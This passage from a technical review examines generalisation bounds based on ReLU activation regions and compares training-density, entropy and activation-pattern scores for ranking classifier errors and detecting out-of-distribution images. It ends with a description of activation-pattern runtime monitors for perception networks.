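| (1,0,1), (0,1,1) and (0,0,0), unseen | 1, 1, 2, 3 | 1.36 | 0.109 |

The pattern (1,1,0) has about twice the density of the unseen patterns. Its region contains only one example, like the other occupied regions, but all the other training patterns are one flip away.

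### The smoothed error

The next step is to divide the training error among the regions, including the empty ones. Let rₙ be the error on example n, so that the training error is R̂ = (r₁ + … + r_N)/N. For each example, define

Zₙ = Σ P(h)·k(h, hₙ),

where the sum runs over all regions h. The fractions P(h)·k(h, hₙ)/Zₙ then add up to 1, so we can multiply each rₙ by their sum without changing anything. Collecting the terms that belong to the same region gives

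R̂ = Σ P(h)·R*(h), with R*(h) = (1/N) Σ k(h, hₙ)·rₙ / Zₙ.

The first sum runs over regions and the second over training examples. R*(h) is the smoothed error of region h. Its average over regions, weighted by P(h), is exactly the training error.

Suppose the small network is wrong on (1, 1) and right on the other three training examples, so the training error is 25%. For the wrong example, Z is about 0.46, so the smoothed error of its region is 1/(4 × 0.46), or 54%. The smoothed error is 33% for each pattern at distance 1 from that region's pattern, 7% at distance 2 and 0.6% at distance 3.

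The empty region (1,0,1) and the occupied region (1,1,0) both get 33%, even though the network is right about the only example in (1,1,0). Smoothing replaces a region's own results with a blend of its neighbours' results. This is unavoidable for an empty region, but in an occupied one it can hide how well the network does on the region's own examples.

### The theorem and its proof

Ji and colleagues prove that, for any one region h and any δ, with probability above 1 − δ,

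E[R*(h)] ≤ R*(h) + (1/P(h))·√(log(2/δ) / 2N).

The expectation on the left is over new training sets with the same number of examples in each region. The last term, the gap, uses the size N of the whole training set instead of the number of examples in the region, so it is finite whenever P(h) is positive.

The proof needs the region counts to be fixed, because P(h) and every Zₙ are then constants and R*(h) is a sum of N independent terms. Since Zₙ is a sum of non-negative numbers and one of them is P(h)·k(h, hₙ), it is at least that large. Each term of R*(h) therefore lies between 0 and 1/(N·P(h)). The usual argument behind Hoeffding's inequality then shows that, for any positive t, the chance of R*(h) deviating from its expectation by ε or more in a given direction is at most

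exp(t²/(8N·P(h)²) − tε).

This is smallest at t = 4Nε·P(h)², where it equals exp(−2Nε²·P(h)²). Allowing for deviations in both directions doubles it. Setting the result equal to δ and solving for ε gives the gap.

At δ = 0.05, the small network's gap is 6.3 for (1,0,1) and 3.0 for (1,1,0). An error can't exceed 1, so neither bound constrains it. If the four occupied regions held equal numbers of examples, reducing the gap to 0.1 would take about 15,700 examples in total for (1,0,1) and about 3,600 for (1,1,0).

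Much of this width comes from the step that bounds each term. It replaces Zₙ with one of its summands, which cancels the weight k(h, hₙ). The step therefore treats an example three flips away as if it could affect R*(h) as much as one in the region itself. Using the actual bound k(h, hₙ)/(N·Zₙ) for each term gives far smaller gaps, 0.64 for (1,0,1) and 1.00 for (1,1,0), and the denser pattern now has the wider gap.

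The order flips because the smoothed error tends to be larger where the density is higher. It is not an ordinary average, so it can exceed 100%. If the small network were wrong on all four training examples, the smoothed error would be 145% for (1,1,0), 97% for the other seen patterns and 73% for the unseen ones.

An ordinary weighted average, Σ k(h, hₙ)·rₙ / w(h), would be 100% in every region in this case. Hoeffding's inequality applies to it too, with w(h)²/Σ k(h, hₙ)² in place of the number of examples. This effective count is 2.5 for (1,0,1) and 3.8 for (1,1,0), and the gaps are 0.87 and 0.70, so the denser pattern again has the smaller gap. It is therefore reasonable here to think that density makes an estimate more precise, but the theorem is a roundabout way of supporting this. The ordinary average also has a weakness, because a pattern equally far from all the training examples would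 have an effective count of N, the highest possible, however far away they were.

### What the bound leaves out

Ji and colleagues call E[R*(h)] the "true error", but it is not the expected error on new inputs from region h. The expectation is over imagined training sets with the same region counts as the actual one, so a region that is empty in the actual set is empty in all of them. For an empty region, the theorem describes how much a blend of errors from other regions would vary if the examples in those regions were replaced with new ones, and the calculation doesn't include the error inside the empty region.

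No calculation on the training set can determine the error in a region with no training example. The two tasks described earlier differ at (2, −0.5) but share a training set, so their densities, smoothed errors and bounds are all identical.

Bounding the region's own error requires an assumption about how much the error can change between patterns. Suppose that flipping one unit changes a region's true error by at most L. The true error of h then differs from the weighted average of the other regions' true errors by at most L times the weighted average distance to the training examples. This average distance is 1.12 for (1,0,1) and 0.65 for (1,1,0), so with L = 5 percentage points, smoothing could bias the estimate by up to 5.6 and 3.2 points respectively. Nothing guarantees that L is small, because a single flip may carry an input across the boundary between two classes.

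The theorem also treats the network as fixed, but training fitted it to the same examples that appear in the bound. Consider a network that has memorised random labels for 60,000 images in ten classes. If we record no units, there is only one region, P(h) is 1, and the gap at δ = 0.05 is 0.55 percentage points. The training error is zero, so the theorem would bound the true error below 1%, but the error on new images is 90%. Computing the densities and errors from held-out examples would avoid this problem, although fewer examples would be available.

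The guarantee also covers only one region at a time. For it to hold in all C regions at once, log(2/δ) would have to become log(2C/δ).

When there are many patterns, P(h) becomes tiny. Listing the patterns that can occur is impractical for large networks, so Ji and colleagues include all 2^M combinations of the M recorded units. The weights around any pattern then add up to the same number, which makes the total easy to compute. But this also assigns some of the density to impossible patterns. In the small network, one such pattern, (0,0,1), receives 3.2% of the density, and P(h) for (1,0,1) falls from 0.109 to 0.105.

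With 100 recorded units and k = exp(−H²/2), the weights around a pattern add up to about 4,140. Even if all 60,000 training examples had the same pattern, that pattern's P(h) would be only 1/4,140, and its gap would be about 23, or 2,300%. Every other pattern would have a larger gap.

### Ranking instead of certifying

Ji and colleagues accept that the bound is loose and use it only to rank regions by reliability. They acknowledge that a region with a higher bound does not necessarily have a higher error, and describe inferring one from the other as a leap of faith that their experiments support.

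If the training error is zero, every smoothed error is also zero. Only the gap remains, and its ranking of the regions depends only on their density. N, δ and the total over all regions don't affect this ranking, so we can compute it from w(h) alone.

A small training error has nearly the same effect. The limit on each term in the proof also gives R*(h) ≤ R̂/P(h), so the gap exceeds the smoothed error in every region once the training error is below √(log(2/δ)/(2N)). In Ji and colleagues' experiments on small colour photographs, N was 42,500 and δ was 0.001 in 17 of 20 runs, which gives a threshold of about 0.95% for those runs. A network that fits its training set almost perfectly has a training error below this threshold, so its smoothed errors can do little more than adjust a ranking of regions by density.

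Ji and colleagues also chose δ by searching for the value that ranked held-out images best. One run used 0.9, which would guarantee only that the bound holds with probability at least 10%. When the bound is used for ranking, δ controls how much density counts relative to smoothed error.

### Choosing the weighting function

Ideally, k would weight the examples from other regions so that they reproduced the errors in h. Ji and colleagues describe such a function, but finding it would require knowing those errors, so they use one that depends on Hamming distance and has an adjustable width ρ. The table shows how k = exp(−H²/2ρ²) behaves in the small network, again with only the training example (1, 1) wrong.

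| Width ρ | w(h) for (1,0,1) | w(h) for (1,1,0) | Smoothed error of (1,1,1) | Of (1,0,1) and (1,1,0) | Of (1,0,0) and (0,1,0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.27 | 1.41 | 100% | 14% | 0.03% |
| 1 | 1.36 | 2.82 | 54% | 33% | 7% |
| 3 | 3.30 | 3.84 | 29% | 27% | 23% |

A narrow function barely changes each region's own record but leaves empty regions with very little evidence. At ρ = 0.5, the gap is 14 for (1,0,1), compared with 2.7 for (1,1,0). A wide function gives every region plenty of evidence but makes the regions hard to tell apart. At ρ = 3, the gaps are 5.0 and 4.3, and the smoothed errors all move towards the overall training error of 25%.

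At the narrow extreme, an example counts only in its own region. R*(h) is then the region's ordinary average error, and empty regions again have no bound. The gap in an occupied region is √(N/Nᵢ) times the gap in the simple Hoeffding bound, so it is ten times as wide for a region with 600 of 60,000 examples. At the wide extreme, all examples count equally everywhere, so every region is assigned the whole network's training error and the gap is the same for all regions.

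The right width depends on how far errors carry over from one pattern to another. This can't be determined from the training set alone, especially if its errors are all zero, so Ji and colleagues tried nine widths per architecture and kept the one that worked best on held-out images. The selected widths ranged from 48 to 128 for the image classifier VGG16 and from 16 to 24 for ResNet-50, so examples that differ in dozens of units can still count as evidence.

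### A bound that holds for trained networks

A valid bound on a trained network's overall error is possible if the regions are chosen independently of the network and its training set. Activation regions don't qualify, because training determines where they are. Than and Phan (2025), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks without any modification*, divide the inputs into 200 regions that do. With 1,281,167 ImageNet training images, each region holds about 6,400 images on average.

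The general bound includes the highest expected error in any cell without training examples. That number is unknown, so the computed version replaces it with the largest possible error, which is 100% for classification. This worst-case assumption is acceptable with 200 cells, but it would make the bound useless if nearly all new inputs fell in empty cells.

Than and Phan report bounds below 100%, with at least 95% confidence, for all 30 networks they tested. For one large vision transformer, the bound is 30.0% when the cells are built from separate validation images, and the measured test error is 20.3%.

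A network with a smaller bound can still have a larger test error. ResNet-152 V2's bound of 31.7% is higher than the transformer's, but its test error of 17.7% is lower. When cells are built around random points in the input space, the bound is always the training error plus 36.65 percentage points, so the ranking of the 30 networks by this bound depends only on their training error.

### Do fewer regions mean better generalisation?

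The first version of Ji and colleagues' paper also drew a conclusion about whole networks. Averaging the theorem over all C regions, weighted by P(h), turns the factor 1/P(h) into C and gives

average of E[R*(h)] ≤ R̂ + C·√(log(2/δ) / 2N).

They concluded that networks with fewer activation regions generalise better, all else being equal. They also suggested that more training data helps only while √N grows faster than C, and that this might be connected to double descent.

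The factor C comes from bounding the regions separately and then averaging the bounds. The average of the smoothed errors equals the training error, so under the same assumptions Hoeffding's inequality applies to it directly and gives the same bound without C. With 60,000 examples and δ = 0.05, the bound with C exceeds 100% at 181 regions. The number of regions therefore affects how loose this bound is, but the derivation is no evidence that it affects the error itself.

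Ji and colleagues note that recording no units gives C = 1 and the smallest gap. They therefore require recording every unit when comparing networks. This makes the comparison consistent, but the factor C is still unnecessary.

The revised hypothesis, which is more cautious, suggests that a network generalises better if more of its test inputs fall in dense regions, and that dense regions are more likely when the training examples are spread over fewer patterns. Ji and colleagues call this "an intuition rather than a formal result". Because the hypothesis is about where test inputs fall, a network could have an enormous number of regions and still satisfy it.

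The total number of activation regions does not predict errors reliably. The widest networks that Gamba and colleagues trained had the most regions but not the most errors. In Muthivhi and van Zyl's results for seven training methods, the correlation between the number of regions and accuracy is about +0.43 on MNIST and +0.49 on FashionMNIST, so methods with more regions were, if anything, more accurate. Seven methods are too few to establish a trend, and there are exceptions. On FashionMNIST, a network trained with triplet loss, which pulls images of the same class together, had about half as many regions as the ordinary classifier but was more accurate (82.0% against 80.1%).

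A much stronger result, from *Understanding Nonlinear Implicit Bias via Region Counts in Input Space* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2025), uses a different kind of region, a connected set of inputs with the same predicted label. If the small network labels inputs "A" where its output exceeds 0.5 and "B" elsewhere, it has three such regions, a band of A with B on either side, but seven activation regions. The counts differ because a unit can add activation regions without changing any label.

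Li and colleagues trained image classifiers on CIFAR-10 with 27 combinations of learning rate, batch size and weight decay. They drew lines between random pairs of training images, checked the predicted label at 200 points along each line, and counted the stretches with a constant label. The average count correlated with the generalisation gap (the difference between training and test error) at 0.98 within each of three architectures and at 0.93 across all three together. Across nine architectures and three data sets, the correlation ranged from 0.78 to 0.98.

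The correlation appears only late in training. For ResNet-18 it was −0.53 after 20 epochs and 0.98 after 100, while the average count rose only from 3.14 to 3.25. The count therefore distinguishes training settings at the end of training but does not track how a network's gap grows over time. Higher learning rates and smaller batches lowered both the count and the gap, so a low count may be a result of good settings rather than the reason they work. Either way, these results do not support the claim about activation regions.

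A more direct test is to add activation regions on purpose. *Region Seeding via Pre-Activation Regularization* (Wei, Qi and Shen, 2026) adds a penalty that pulls each unit's total towards zero on the training examples. Within a region, the distance from an input to a unit's boundary is the size of the unit's total divided by how steeply the total changes. Smaller totals therefore tend to bring boundaries closer to the data and divide the surrounding space into smaller regions. The penalty is strongest early in training and then fades.

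On a toy problem with 500 points in two dimensions, Wei and colleagues counted every region and found that the penalty increased their number and improved performance. On ImageNet, the penalty raised accuracy early in training and left final accuracy the same or slightly higher. If extra regions near the data were harmful in themselves, accuracy should have fallen. The ImageNet result is weaker evidence because the regions were counted exactly only on the toy problem, and the extra regions may not last once the penalty fades.

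One rigorous result links activation regions to generalisation, but it concerns regions that contain training inputs. Kharel, Kuzborskij and colleagues (2026), in *Generalization in Nonlinear Least Squares via Learned Feature Geometry*, study networks trained by least squares with a penalty on large weights. Their bound depends on an effective dimension, which measures how strongly the fitted predictions respond to noise in the training labels. For networks with one hidden layer, they bound this dimension by an expression that grows with the number of regions containing training inputs, but not with the number of empty regions.

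If nearly every example has its own region, as He and colleagues found in convolutional networks, the number of occupied regions is close to N and this version of the bound is uninformative. In Kharel and colleagues' experiment, the number of occupied regions was orders of magnitude below the network's 51,712 parameters, but it could not have exceeded 2,048 because there were only 2,048 inputs. Their bound also compares the training error with the error on new noisy labels for the same inputs, so it cannot be used to predict a network's error on an input in an empty region.

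## Ranking test inputs by the training density around their pattern

Ji and colleagues' bound is far too loose to certify a single prediction, but it can still rank predictions. If a network is wrong more often where few training examples have similar patterns, a user could accept the predictions with the highest training density and pass the rest to a person. How well this works depends on what the user wants to use the score for.

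### Estimating, ranking and detecting

Estimating an input's error means giving the probability that the prediction is wrong, such as 12%. Ranking is easier, because wrong predictions only have to score worse than right ones. Detection means distinguishing out-of-distribution inputs from ordinary ones, whether or not the network gets them right.

The test input (2, −0.5) has a training density of 1.36. To estimate the probability of error from this density, we could measure how often the network was wrong on labelled held-out inputs with densities near 1.36. This estimate would be fair for new inputs from the same source as the held-out inputs, but could be badly off for inputs from another source.

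A network can also learn to estimate reliability directly. Bi (2026), in *Decomposing A Neural Learner*, trains a second network alongside the classifier to output the probability that an input is informative about its label. In one example, accuracy is 74% overall but differs greatly between regions of the input space. However, the second network learns from the same labelled examples as the classifier, so it also has to extrapolate where there are none.

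### How to grade a ranking

Rankings are usually graded by AUROC, which the detection paper *DAVIS* (2026) describes as the probability that a random ordinary input scores higher than a random out-of-distribution one. For ranking by error, we instead compare a random correct prediction with a random incorrect one. A random ranking scores 0.5 on average, and a perfect ranking scores 1.

Suppose the small network is wrong on (2, −0.5) and (−0.5, 2), which both have a density of 1.36. It is right on (0.2, 0.6), (2, 2) and (−1, −1), with densities of 2.82, 1.88 and 1.36. Of the six pairs of one wrong and one right prediction, the wrong one has the lower density in four, and the densities tie in two. Each tie counts as half, so the AUROC is (4 + 1)/6, or about 0.83.

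A second grade is the accuracy of the accepted predictions, averaged over all possible thresholds. Accuracy is 100% if we accept only the densest one or two inputs, and 60% if we accept all five. Drawing straight lines between these points and averaging over the share of inputs accepted gives 88%. This is 28 points above the network's accuracy because the hardest inputs are rejected first, not because the network has improved. Rejecting inputs at random would leave the expected accuracy at 60%.

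This second grade has a ceiling that depends on the network. If the network's accuracy is a, a perfect ranking keeps accepted accuracy at 100% until the accepted share c reaches a, after which it is a/c. The average is therefore

a + ∫ₐ¹ (a/c) dc = a(1 − ln a),

or about 95% for a network that is right 70% of the time.

A score can do well at one task and badly at another. Ji and colleagues compared nine scores on a VGG16 network trained on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. The distance from an input's internal features to those of the nearest class was the best score for detecting SVHN house numbers, with an AUROC of 0.833. It ranked seventh for detecting the network's own errors, with an AUROC of 0.739.

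### Training density against softmax entropy

Ji and colleagues trained VGG16 and ResNet50 networks on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, with five random seeds for each combination. Each network had 42,500 training images, 7,500 validation images and 10,000 test images. They compared each test image's pattern in the last ReLU layer with the patterns of all the training images, weighting each comparison by a Gaussian function of Hamming distance. They used the logarithm of the resulting bound as the score, which leaves the ranking unchanged. For a well-fitted network, this is nearly a ranking by training density, so the score can fairly be called a density score.

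They chose ρ and δ using the validation images and no images from other sources, so the detection results are more realistic than those of many detectors.

The strongest competitor was softmax entropy. The softmax function turns a classifier's outputs into a probability for each class. The entropy of these probabilities, −Σ p log p, is zero when one class has all the probability and highest when all classes are equally likely. Another competitor, cluster distance, groups the training images by their internal features and measures how far a new input is from the nearest group. The table gives the AUROC for VGG16 and then for ResNet50.

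| Training set and task | Softmax entropy | Cluster distance | Density score |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, own errors | 0.914 / 0.890 | 0.901 / 0.867 | 0.907 / 0.889 |
| CIFAR-100, own errors | 0.856 / 0.859 | 0.722 / 0.824 | 0.864 / 0.827 |
| CIFAR-10, detecting CIFAR-100 | 0.853 / 0.822 | 0.862 / 0.867 | 0.858 / 0.862 |
| CIFAR-10, detecting SVHN | 0.869 / 0.858 | 0.870 / 0.892 | 0.886 / 0.915 |
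| CIFAR-100, detecting CIFAR-10 | 0.725 / 0.745 | 0.639 / 0.754 | 0.738 / 0.750 |
| CIFAR-100, detecting SVHN | 0.786 / 0.814 | 0.561 / 0.810 | 0.797 / 0.807 |

Entropy identifies the network's own errors better than the density score in three of the four comparisons. The largest gap is for ResNet50 on CIFAR-100, 0.859 against 0.827, where both scores varied by only about 0.004 between seeds. For detection, the density score does better than entropy in seven of eight comparisons and averages 0.827 against 0.809. It does better than cluster distance in only four of the eight, but cluster distance sometimes fails badly, as with VGG16 on CIFAR-100.

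In their summary, Ji and colleagues put the density score 0.006 behind the best method on average for the network's own errors, but that figure matches only the two CIFAR-10 networks. With the CIFAR-100 networks included, the density score is 0.011 behind on average and entropy is 0.003 behind. So the density score is better at detection than at ranking errors, although the theory behind it is about errors.

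According to the abstract, rejecting the images with the highest bounds raises accuracy by up to 20 percentage points. This gain is for VGG16 on CIFAR-100 and uses the average over thresholds described above. The network classifies 70.4% of all test images correctly, and the average accuracy of accepted predictions is 90.4%. Rejecting by entropy gives 89.5% on the same network. For ResNet50 on CIFAR-100, accuracy rises from 72.9% to 90.2% with the density score and to 91.6% with entropy. On CIFAR-10, the results for the two scores differ by at most 0.1 points.

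The average accuracies that Ji and colleagues report for one competing score, the highest softmax probability, look wrong. For ResNet50 on CIFAR-10, ranking predictions by this score gave an average accuracy of 83.2%, below the 90.8% from accepting every prediction, even though its AUROC of 0.895 was the best of the nine scores. No ranking with that AUROC could produce such a low average. The likely cause is that they spaced their thresholds evenly over each score's range. If many images have a highest probability of almost exactly 1, even the strictest threshold accepts them all at once, and the average leaves out smaller accepted shares. The AUROC is therefore the safer basis for comparison.

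The last ReLU layer comes just before the outputs, so its pattern probably contains much of the same information as the softmax probabilities, which would explain why density and entropy perform so similarly. Entropy also takes much less computation because it needs only the network's output, while the density score took about 20 minutes of preparation per setting and then 2 to 10 minutes per network to score the test images. The density score's main practical advantage is that it also works for networks that output a plain number instead of class probabilities.

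The two scores differ in which unfamiliar images they rank as reliable. Ji and colleagues gave CIFAR-100 images to a ResNet50 trained on CIFAR-10 and sorted the 100 classes by median rank. The density score tended to rate mammals and vehicles, which resemble the CIFAR-10 classes, as more reliable than the rest. Its correlation was 0.51, compared with 0.25 for entropy and 0.43 for the next best method.

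### What the experiments leave untested

Ji and colleagues recorded only the last ReLU layer, so each of their regions can contain many linear pieces, while the theory is about regions in which the network is linear. They also counted impossible patterns, but this matters less because it doesn't affect a ranking by density.

The experiments show that errors are more common among inputs whose last-layer patterns are far from those of the training images, but they don't show this for full activation patterns. They also don't compare accuracy on seen and unseen patterns, because the score treats a seen pattern as just another case of having a training example nearby.

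Ji and colleagues expect the method to improve if a fuller version becomes practical, but this is uncertain because recording more layers can help with one task and hurt another. Yahiaoui and colleagues tried different sets of layers in another detector that uses internal activations, on a network trained on CIFAR-100. Adding the last four convolutional layers of each block to the layer before the outputs raised the AUROC from 0.835 to 0.899 for very different images, such as digits and textures, but lowered it from 0.796 to 0.762 for similar photographs from other classes. Early layers respond to edges and colours, which photographs of a cat and an unfamiliar animal share.

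Space folding can also distort a density score. *The Space Between* (2025) illustrates regions that are closer to each other in Hamming distance than to a region lying between them in input space. For a test input in one of the outer regions, the score would therefore give more weight to evidence from the other outer region than to evidence from the nearer one in between.

### Scores that use the nearest pattern or single units

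*Detection of out-of-distribution samples using binary neuron activation patterns* (Olber, Radlak and colleagues, 2022) uses only the Hamming distance to the nearest training pattern. In the small network this distance is 0 for every seen pattern and 1 for every unseen one, so it doesn't distinguish (1,1,0) from (1,0,0), which has a lower training density around it.

A convolutional layer has many channels, each of which applies one filter across the whole image. Olber and colleagues take the strongest response in each channel and record a 1 if it exceeds a percentile threshold and a 0 otherwise. Many channels marked 0 may still be active, so these are not quite activation patterns. Using one bit per channel keeps the patterns short enough to store and compare quickly. The method then combines votes from several layers to decide whether the input is out-of-distribution.

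They tested the method on VGG16 and ResNet-50 with 308 combinations of three data sets, one for training the classifier, one for tuning the detector and one for testing it. Tuning on one foreign source and testing on another is sensible, but it still gives the detector more help than Ji and colleagues gave theirs. On VGG16, the method's average AUROC was 0.914. The next best was 0.884, for the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far an input's features are from the nearest class average and adjusts for how much features normally vary in each direction. Using the highest softmax probability gave only 0.762. On ResNet-50, the method's average was almost the same as ODIN's (0.857 against 0.856). ODIN is a detector that adjusts the softmax probabilities and slightly perturbs the input.

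The pattern method did clearly worse than ODIN in some of the settings behind these averages. With VGG16 trained on CIFAR-10, ODIN reached an AUROC of 0.915, while the better-scoring version of the pattern method reached 0.836. With ResNet-50 trained on CIFAR-100, the figures were 0.760 and 0.661. The pattern method did best on simple greyscale images, where its AUROC was above 0.98, and on Tiny ImageNet with VGG16.

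Liu, Tian and colleagues (2023), in *Neuron Activation Coverage*, look at each unit separately. Their score is high if the training images often put each unit in a state similar to the one the new input produces. A simplified version with on-off states takes the share of training examples that match the input at each unit, then averages over the units. For the pattern (1,0,1), three of the small network's four training examples match the state of unit 1, one matches unit 2 and one matches unit 3, so the average is 5/12, or 42%. For (1,1,0) it is 75%. Dividing the mean Hamming distance to the training patterns by the number of units and subtracting the result from 1 gives the same average, so this is a density score in which each training pattern's weight falls linearly with distance.

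Such scores can miss new combinations of familiar states. If half the training examples have the pattern (1,0) and half have (0,1), the unseen pattern (1,1) has an average match of 50%, the same as the two seen patterns.

The score uses more than on-off states. Liu and colleagues multiply each unit's output by a gradient that reflects how much the unit contributes to the network's confidence. On ImageNet, with a threshold that accepts 95% of ordinary images, 35.7% of out-of-distribution images also passed when the score used raw outputs from the last block of layers. Including the gradient reduced this to 16.6%. Much of the score's strength may therefore come from the network's confidence, which softmax entropy also measures.

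With a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-100, the score had an average AUROC of 0.870 over four foreign data sets, compared with 0.829 for the best of the 21 earlier methods. On one of the four, photographs of places, it did much worse than that method, with 0.731 against 0.834. The average of 0.870 came from using all four blocks of the network, and the last block alone gave 0.584, barely above chance. So the last layer may not be enough for other scores, even though its patterns gave good results in Ji and colleagues' networks.

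*Revisiting Neural Activation Coverage for Uncertainty Estimation* (2026) adapts the method to networks that predict numbers, for which softmax entropy isn't available. On six of ten data sets, its score tracked whether an input was out-of-distribution better than an ensemble of ten networks and another standard method did. But the out-of-distribution inputs were artificial, with a mean four standard deviations from that of the real data, a much more obvious shift than many real ones. The tuning also used additional generated inputs.

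### How pattern scores compare on recent benchmarks

As of 2026, scores that use activation patterns are competitive detectors, but their lead over simple methods depends on how different the foreign images are. Yahiaoui and colleagues' detector groups the training images in each class by how often each channel is active, which is a coarse summary of the activation pattern. For each group, it stores the lowest and highest values of several internal features. A new image's score is the number of its features that fall outside these ranges, and one version also averages over classes using the softmax probabilities. The table gives that version's AUROC for obviously different images ("far") and for similar-looking images from other classes ("near").

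| Score | CIFAR-10, far / near | CIFAR-100, far / near | ImageNet, far / near |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest softmax probability | 0.907 / 0.880 | 0.778 / 0.803 | 0.852 / 0.760 |
| Distance to nearest training features | 0.930 / 0.906 | 0.824 / 0.802 | 0.902 / 0.711 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.897 / 0.842 | 0.694 / 0.587 | 0.743 / 0.554 |
| Yahiaoui and colleagues | 0.945 / 0.907 | 0.887 / 0.800 | 0.951 / 0.786 |

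The new detector is clearly better than the highest softmax probability on far images, but no better on near images for CIFAR-100. On ImageNet, SCALE, a method that rescales the network's activations, outperforms the new detector on both far images (0.965) and near images (0.814).

Grouping images by activation seems to contribute little to the detector's success. When Yahiaoui and colleagues grouped them by other features, the AUROC changed by less than 0.015. They also tried storing only the ranges for how often each channel is active, the closest they came to a pure pattern score. This gave 0.958 on far images for CIFAR-10, the best of all the features they tried, but 0.721 on near images for CIFAR-100, the worst. Activation patterns thus seem much better for detecting a very different kind of image than for detecting an unfamiliar class of the same kind.

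The simple methods have also improved. *Mahalanobis++* (Müller and Hein, 2025) traced the uneven performance of the Mahalanobis distance to large variations in the length of the feature vectors. Scaling every vector to length 1 improved detection consistently across 44 ImageNet models. *MahaVar* (2026) reports an average AUROC of 0.879 for this version on ImageNet, compared with 0.838 for nearest neighbours and 0.810 for the highest softmax probability. On CIFAR-10, nearest neighbours come first with 0.918, so the best simple method also depends on the data.

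For a particularly hard test, Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues (*Fi-ImageNet-1k*, September 2026) collected 655 pictures from ImageNet's own validation set that belong to none of its 1,000 classes, such as a tropical fish labelled "electric ray". They ran 21 detectors on eight classifiers. At a threshold that accepts 95% of ordinary images, even the best combination of detector and classifier let 64.4% of these pictures through. By this measure, a version of the Mahalanobis distance was the best detector for six of the eight classifiers. Liu and colleagues' score was the best for one, where it let 73.3% through.

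All of these benchmarks measure detection, so they provide little evidence about whether training density would help a user find a modern classifier's mistakes on ordinary images. The most direct evidence on that is still Ji and colleagues' results, in which entropy did slightly better than training density.

### Predicting accuracy without labels

A user with a large unlabelled test set may care less about single predictions than about the network's overall accuracy on the set. The simplest pattern-based estimate would use u, the share of inputs with unseen patterns. If accuracy is s on seen patterns and t on unseen ones, then

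accuracy = (1 − u)·s + u·t.

The formula predicts accuracy on a new test set only if s and t stay the same, and there is no reason why they should. In Joyce and Verschelde's largest MNIST network, 68% of test images had unseen patterns. If s was 100%, t was about 91%. With these values fixed, the formula would predict at least 91% accuracy on any test set, even one of upside-down digits. In a large network, u is close to 100% for almost every test set, so it can't be used to tell an easy test set from a hard one.

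The share of test inputs with unseen patterns is also misleading for comparing networks. In Joyce and Verschelde's experiments, larger networks had more unseen patterns but higher accuracy. The average training density around the test inputs' patterns may be more useful, because it still varies when every pattern is unseen, but Ji and colleagues tested density only on individual inputs.

Liu and colleagues used activations to compare whole networks. They measured how much of each unit's range the training images cover and checked whether this predicted accuracy on images in a new style, such as sketches instead of photographs. Within each training run, they compared versions of the network taken at regular intervals. For ViT-B/16, a vision transformer, coverage had an average rank correlation of 0.41 with accuracy on the new style, compared with 0.30 for ordinary validation accuracy. For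 ResNet-50, the correlations were 0.50 for coverage and 0.49 for validation accuracy. Choosing the network by coverage raised accuracy on the new style by an average of 0.2 to 1.1 points, depending on the architecture. However, coverage depends only on the network and its training images, so it is the same for every test set. It can help choose a network but can't show which test sets that network will perform poorly on.

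Other label-free estimates of accuracy use the network's outputs. One averages the highest softmax probability for each input. This is accurate if the probabilities match how often the network is right, for example if 80% of its predictions with 80% probability are correct. It often fails on new sources, where, as Müller and Hein note, networks can be wrong with high confidence. A second method corrects for some of this with labelled data from the old source. If the network is 90% accurate there, we find the confidence level that 90% of the old inputs exceed. If 70% of the new inputs exceed the same level, we predict 70% accuracy. Training density could replace confidence in this procedure. A third method trains two networks from different random weights and uses the share of inputs on which they agree as the estimate, which is too high if both make the same mistakes.

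All of these methods fail if the correct outputs change while the inputs stay the same, because nothing they measure would change. A small labelled sample avoids this problem. By Hoeffding's inequality, labelling 185 randomly chosen inputs from the new source is enough to estimate the network's accuracy there to within 10 percentage points with 95% confidence.

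## Warning when a pattern is new

A self-driving car needs a decision about every camera image, which a ranking alone doesn't provide. A pattern monitor gives a yes-or-no answer for each input by storing the patterns seen in training and raising a warning when a new input's pattern is not among them. If it recorded every unit of a large network, it would warn about almost every input, because region coverage would be close to zero. A usable monitor therefore has to record few units or accept patterns that are close to a stored one.

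### How the monitor works

Cheng, Nührenberg and Yasuoka (2018), in *Runtime Monitoring Neuron Activation Patterns*, choose one ReLU layer near the output of a trained network, where units tend to respond to high-level features. They run the training images through the network and, for each class, store the layer's patterns for the images that the network classifies correctly. This set is the class's "comfort zone". They enlarge it by adding every pattern that differs in one unit from a pattern already in the zone, and do this γ times. The zone then contains every pattern within Hamming distance γ of a stored one.

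The network predicts a class for each new input, and the monitor looks for the input's pattern only in that class's zone. It can therefore warn about a pattern that occurred in training, if every example that produced it belonged to another class or was misclassified.

Suppose the three-unit network labels an input A if its output exceeds 0.5 and B otherwise, and labels all four training examples correctly. A's zone starts with the pattern (1,1,0), and B's with (0,1,0), (1,0,0) and (1,1,1). The network outputs 1 for the test input (2, −0.5), so it predicts A. The input's pattern (1,0,1) differs from (1,1,0) in two units, so the monitor warns at γ = 0 and γ = 1 but not at γ = 2. At γ = 2, A's zone contains every pattern except (0,0,1), which no input can produce, so the monitor cannot warn about any prediction of A at this or any larger γ.

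*Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (2024) points out that recording only on-off states saves memory. Cheng and colleagues save more by storing each zone as a binary decision diagram, a flowchart that checks one unit at a time and stores identical parts only once. Enlarging a zone is easy in this format, because the diagram can skip a unit whose state doesn't matter. For example, the patterns within distance 1 of (1,1,0) are those that match (–,1,0), (1,–,0) or (1,1,–), where a dash allows either state. With 40 units, each stored pattern has 820 others within distance 2, but a lookup still checks each recorded unit at most once, however many patterns the zone contains.

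The diagrams become impractical beyond about 200 units. For larger layers, Cheng and colleagues record only the units that most affect the class's output, as measured by the gradient. In the last hidden layer, this gradient is the weight that connects the unit to the output.

### Silence and false alarms

Cheng and colleagues tested the monitor on MNIST, recording a layer of 40 units, and on a set of German traffic signs. On the traffic signs, they monitored only the stop-sign class and recorded a quarter of a layer's 84 units.

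| Validation images | γ | Share with a warning | Misclassified share of those |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0 | 7.66% | 10.70% |
| MNIST | 1 | 2.01% | 21.89% |
| MNIST | 2 | 0.6% | 31.66% |
| Stop signs | 0 | 32.92% | 10.13% |
| Stop signs | 1 | 15.0% | 19.44% |
| Stop signs | 2 | 7.08% | 41.17% |
| Stop signs | 3 | 4.58% | 54.54% |

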